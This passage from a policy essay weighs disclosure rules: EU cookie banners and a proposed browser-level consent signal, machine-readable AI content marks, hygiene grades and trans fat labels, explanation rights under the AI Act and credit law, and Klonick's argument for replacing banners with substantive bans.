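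A four-month wait would help people most on sites they visit often. Someone who refuses on a news site and returns every day could see the banner about three times a year instead of 365. They would still see it on any site they hadn't visited before. The site also has to store the refusal, usually in a cookie, so people who regularly clear their cookies would gain little. A person who refused on 50 regular sites could still face about 150 banners a year, whereas one browser setting could in principle answer them all.

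By early December 2026, the European Parliament did not appear to have adopted a position, which it must do before negotiations with the Council can begin. It expects to do so in February 2027. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reported in October that Parliament's two lead negotiators were working through more than 1,500 amendments and were far apart. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rejected any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, a conservative, wanted "a real deregulation agenda". In September, 19 organisations asked for the signal to be restored in a form that would bind each company for each purpose (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*). The signal could still return, but Parliament would have to adopt it and then persuade governments that have already rejected it.

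### What publishers, Google and noyb say

Most of the opposition concerns money. A study that Implement Consulting Group produced for Google estimated that a browser-level choice would cut consent rates by at least 60 to 65% and cost European businesses €40 to 50 billion a year in advertising revenue. Its model was Apple's rule that iPhone apps must ask before tracking people across other companies' apps, and it assumed a single browser setting would reduce consent even further.

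noyb calls the figures "completely far-fetched" because they assume one switch for all advertising, whereas the Commission would have let people make exceptions for sites they trusted. Zimmeck adds that publishers earn only about 4% more from targeted advertisements than from other kinds, and that no state using Global Privacy Control has seen its online advertising market disrupted. His 4% doesn't directly contradict Google's estimate, because one figure concerns the income of publishers and the other the sales of companies that advertise. Some of those lost sales would presumably go to competitors, so the loss to the economy should be smaller than the headline. The American experience is also a mild test, since most people there have had to find and switch on the signal themselves. Evidence from California after January 2027 should be more useful.

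If the study is right about consent rates, more than half of today's acceptances depend on asking people repeatedly, on pages the advertising industry has designed. That would be an awkward result for the study's sponsor. But some people might refuse once in a browser menu without thinking about it, just as many now accept.

*Digital Omnibus*, a position paper from the German media group Bertelsmann, makes legal and commercial objections. Valid consent must be specific to a purpose and a company, so Bertelsmann doubts that a general setting could give it. This is a good objection to a setting that consents automatically, but a much weaker one to a setting that refuses automatically, because the GDPR's conditions exist to stop companies from relying on poor consent, and a refusal doesn't have to meet them.

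Its point about power is harder to answer. Some companies that make browsers also sell advertising, and they would control the default setting and the wording of the question. Microsoft's decision about Do Not Track had already shown how much a default can matter. Legislators could set both in law, but they would have to agree on them. Publishers fear handing this power to companies like Google, yet Google lobbied against receiving it.

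noyb also says that the exemption for media companies means they "would therefore not be affected at all". Bertelsmann replies that publishers depend on outside companies to sell and measure their advertisements, and that the exemption may not cover those companies. Bertelsmann seems to have the better of this argument, since the cookies on a newspaper's website mostly matter to its income because of such partners. A clearer exemption would answer the objection, though it would also leave readers with banners on many of the sites they use most.

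### AI marks that a browser could read

The machine-readable marks required by Article 50(2) of the AI Act could also let software label AI content. A privacy signal goes from the user to the website, which must then obey it, whereas an AI mark arrives inside the file, so a browser could read it and display a label even if the website did nothing. The label could look the same on every site and appear in the user's language.

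Users could also choose which labels to see. Someone might want a warning on realistic videos of people but not on cartoons. Seeing fewer labels would reduce the habituation from labelling everything. Pinterest and TikTok already let people ask for less AI-made content, and those settings work only if the platforms know what is AI-made.

Metadata and watermarks have different weaknesses. Metadata in the C2PA standard carries a digital signature, so software can tell if somebody has altered the record. This is an improvement on P3P, where a website could put anything in its code. But anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot. A watermark hidden in the picture is harder to remove, but often only the company that made the watermark can detect it. To check for one, a browser might have to send the pictures its user is looking at to Google or OpenAI, which would reduce the user's privacy.

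The most serious problem is still that the mark can be missing, because some generators don't add one and platforms often strip it out, as the upload tests showed. People would rely more on a browser that labelled every picture it could than on a single platform, so the pictures it couldn't label could mislead more people. The browser could display "origin unknown" for those on request, but the same label would apply to most photographs ever taken. California is due to address the stripping from January 2027, when large platforms will have to detect standard provenance data, show it to users and leave it in the file.

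### Grades and labels that change what businesses do

A disclosure can also help people who never read it, if it changes what companies sell. Restaurant hygiene grades were long the favourite example. Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. Jin and Leslie compared the county with the rest of California in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). They found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

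Later research did not support the finding that restaurant grades reduced illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more hospital data and added other records of illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California shortly before grading began, so illness there would have fallen anyway. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. Inspection scores are also poor evidence, because an inspector who knows that a B will hurt the owner may round up. The grades may still have made some kitchens cleaner, but they are no longer good evidence that a notice in the window keeps people out of hospital.

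The evidence on trans fat is better. From January 2006, American food labels had to state how much trans fat a product contained. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan et al., 2019) combined studies of several kinds of food label. Labelling was associated with a fall of about 64% in the trans fat content of products and about 9% in their salt content, but with no significant change in their calories, saturated fat or fibre.

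Manufacturers also faced pressure from outside the label. New York City restricted trans fat in restaurants during the same period, and newspapers had covered the health risk for years. But the contrast between nutrients suggests that a label is more likely to change an industry's products when companies can reformulate them unnoticed and advertise the result. Most customers couldn't taste the difference when manufacturers replaced one oil with another, and manufacturers could advertise "0 g trans fat". Customers are more likely to notice when sugar or salt is removed. Companies also used the rounding rule, which let them print zero if a serving contained less than half a gram.

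An AI label gives companies little to compete on. A medical chatbot that doctors have tested gets the same "AI" label as one that nobody has tested, so a company can get a better label only by not using AI. Publishing figures that companies can improve would give them more to compete on. For example, a regulator could publish how often each bank's chatbot transfers customers to a person when they ask. A newspaper could repeat the upload test from *Drowning in AI Slop* every year and rank the platforms by how many files they labelled. The lowest-ranked platform would have a reason to improve even if none of its users had noticed a label.

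The restaurant study is a warning about such rankings. A platform might raise its score by learning to recognise the test files, and a bank might do so by promptly transferring customers to employees who can't help them. The publisher of a ranking would need to check occasionally whether fewer people were being deceived, as well as whether scores were rising.

### Notices that come with a right

Learning that a machine is involved matters more if people have a right they can then use. Under an EU directive on financial services sold at a distance, which applies from June 2026, customers who deal with a chatbot or an automated adviser before signing a contract can insist on having a person instead. A notice on a bank's chatbot can therefore inform customers of this right, which people using a shoe shop's chatbot usually don't have.

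Article 86 of the AI Act provides a right to an explanation. It applies if:

- an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system on the Act's list, such as one for hiring or credit scoring (systems for critical infrastructure are excluded);
- the decision has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way;
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

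The organisation must then explain clearly what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but it doesn't have to reconsider the decision. The GDPR goes further for some decisions made entirely by software, letting people contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. But that rule may not cover a rejected job applicant if a manager looked briefly at their file, and Article 86 is meant partly for such cases.

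People also need to know that a high-risk system was involved before they can ask about it. The AI Act requires organisations to tell them, but this duty appears to have been postponed until December 2027. For now, people may have a right to an explanation without getting the notice that would prompt them to use it.

A case from Austria shows how much effort it can take to get an explanation. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check. She fought the credit agency for details, and in 2025 the CJEU held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how it had used her data, and that a copy of the algorithm would not be enough. Hardly anyone would go to court over a €10-a-month phone contract, but other people can now rely on the judgment.

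American credit law has linked notices to rights for about fifty years. A lender that refuses an application must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. If the lender used a credit report, it must also name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. For example, an applicant might learn that the lender refused because of a missed payment, find that the payment belonged to a stranger with a similar name, and have it removed.

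Disputing errors in a credit report can be worthwhile. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2012 on 1,001 people who had checked their credit reports with help from researchers. About a quarter found an error that could matter, a fifth got something corrected, and about 5% moved into a better credit risk class. But the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated, also in 2012, that fewer than one in five Americans obtained a copy of their report each year.

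Use can be much lower than that. KFF, a health policy organisation, found that Americans with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023. Insurers reversed 44% of the appealed refusals. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than average, but many who didn't appeal must also have had good cases.

Such a right can be valuable even if few people use it. A lender that has to give specific reasons needs a scoring system that can produce them, which benefits every applicant, including those who never read the reasons. But an organisation can comply in name only, by sending a standard list of reasons or employing a reviewer who approves whatever the software decided. These rights need the same outside checks as notices, and it is much harder to check whether a reviewer really thought about a case than whether a button exists.

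### Abolishing the banner

Klonick would repeal the rules that produce consent banners rather than try to fix the banners. She thinks better wording won't help because the banners ask individuals to manage something they can't understand or control. She also cites an estimate that Europeans spend 575 million hours a year clicking on banners, or about 77 minutes for each of the EU's 450 million people.

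She also thinks that banners regulate the wrong thing, because advertisers now use other techniques, such as fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its particular combination of settings. This argument is less persuasive for the EU than for California, because the European rules cover storing or reading any information on a device, whether or not it is a cookie. Fnac's fine, for example, concerned an identifier sent by an app, and Bertelsmann complains that regulators read the rules broadly enough to cover almost any internet-connected device.

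Klonick doesn't want to leave people unprotected. Besides browser signals, she suggests:

- banning practices such as real-time bidding, in which companies auction advertising space, along with data about the visitor, while a page loads;
- giving companies a duty of loyalty to their users, like the one a lawyer owes a client;
- requiring products to protect privacy by default.

A ban protects even people who are too tired, hurried or young to read and understand a notice. But legislators have to define the forbidden practice precisely, and they may ban uses that some people want. Regulators would also still have to inspect what companies do, because visitors can't see whether a company has stopped building profiles of them.

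The bigger danger is that lawmakers would carry out only the first half of her plan. Bertelsmann also thinks the law requires consent too often, but it wants to let companies rely on other legal grounds, such as their "legitimate interests". The Council's list of exempt purposes would remove some banners too, but Rudl writes that it would also make some tracking easier. If the EU repealed the duty to ask for consent before agreeing on new limits, people would see fewer banners and companies could track them more.

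### Do notices crowd out stronger rules?

Klonick's most important claim is that banners prevent governments from adopting this better regulation. Governments can point to the banner as proof that they have acted, and officials spend their time enforcing rules about its design. Companies that have paid to comply would rather keep a familiar system than learn a new one.

The EU's record only partly supports this claim. While banners were spreading, the EU adopted the GDPR and later the Digital Services Act, which bans online platforms from targeting ads at children based on profiling. Klonick herself credits banners with raising the awareness that helped people accept the GDPR and California's privacy law. American trans fat labels didn't prevent a stricter rule either. In 2015 regulators decided to remove the main source of the fat from the food supply, and the labels had probably made that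 easier, since many manufacturers had already changed their recipes.

Other reforms did fail. In 2017 the Commission proposed a stricter ePrivacy law that would have put privacy choices in the browser, and it withdrew the proposal in 2025 after years of deadlock. Article 88b has now met similar resistance, which fits Klonick's point that companies prefer what they know. But the governments that opposed Article 88b were reportedly worried about the European economy, and there is little sign that they thought banners already protected people well enough. Commercial lobbying therefore explains the outcome at least as well as crowding out does.

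Defenders of notices reply that regulators and courts need something to enforce. In 2012, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of misleading users of Apple's Safari browser. Google had told them that their default settings would block its tracking cookies, then bypassed those settings. Few users are likely to have read that statement, but it gave the regulator a clear claim to prove false.

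A company can avoid a deception case by promising less. If Google had told Safari users nothing, or had admitted to tracking them, the charge of deception would have been much harder to bring. Fnac was fined despite its accurate banner, because European law also required permission. A notice is therefore most useful to a regulator when a rule also covers the conduct it describes. An AI label contains almost no promises, so a regulator can punish a company for leaving it out but can rarely use its wording against the company.

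Lawmakers can adopt notices and bans together. The AI Act bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools and requires a notice for most other uses. Klonick's warning seems more relevant to AI companions. A reminder every three hours costs the company very little and lets legislators show that they have done something. A limit on designs that make lonely people dependent would cost companies more and be much harder to draft.
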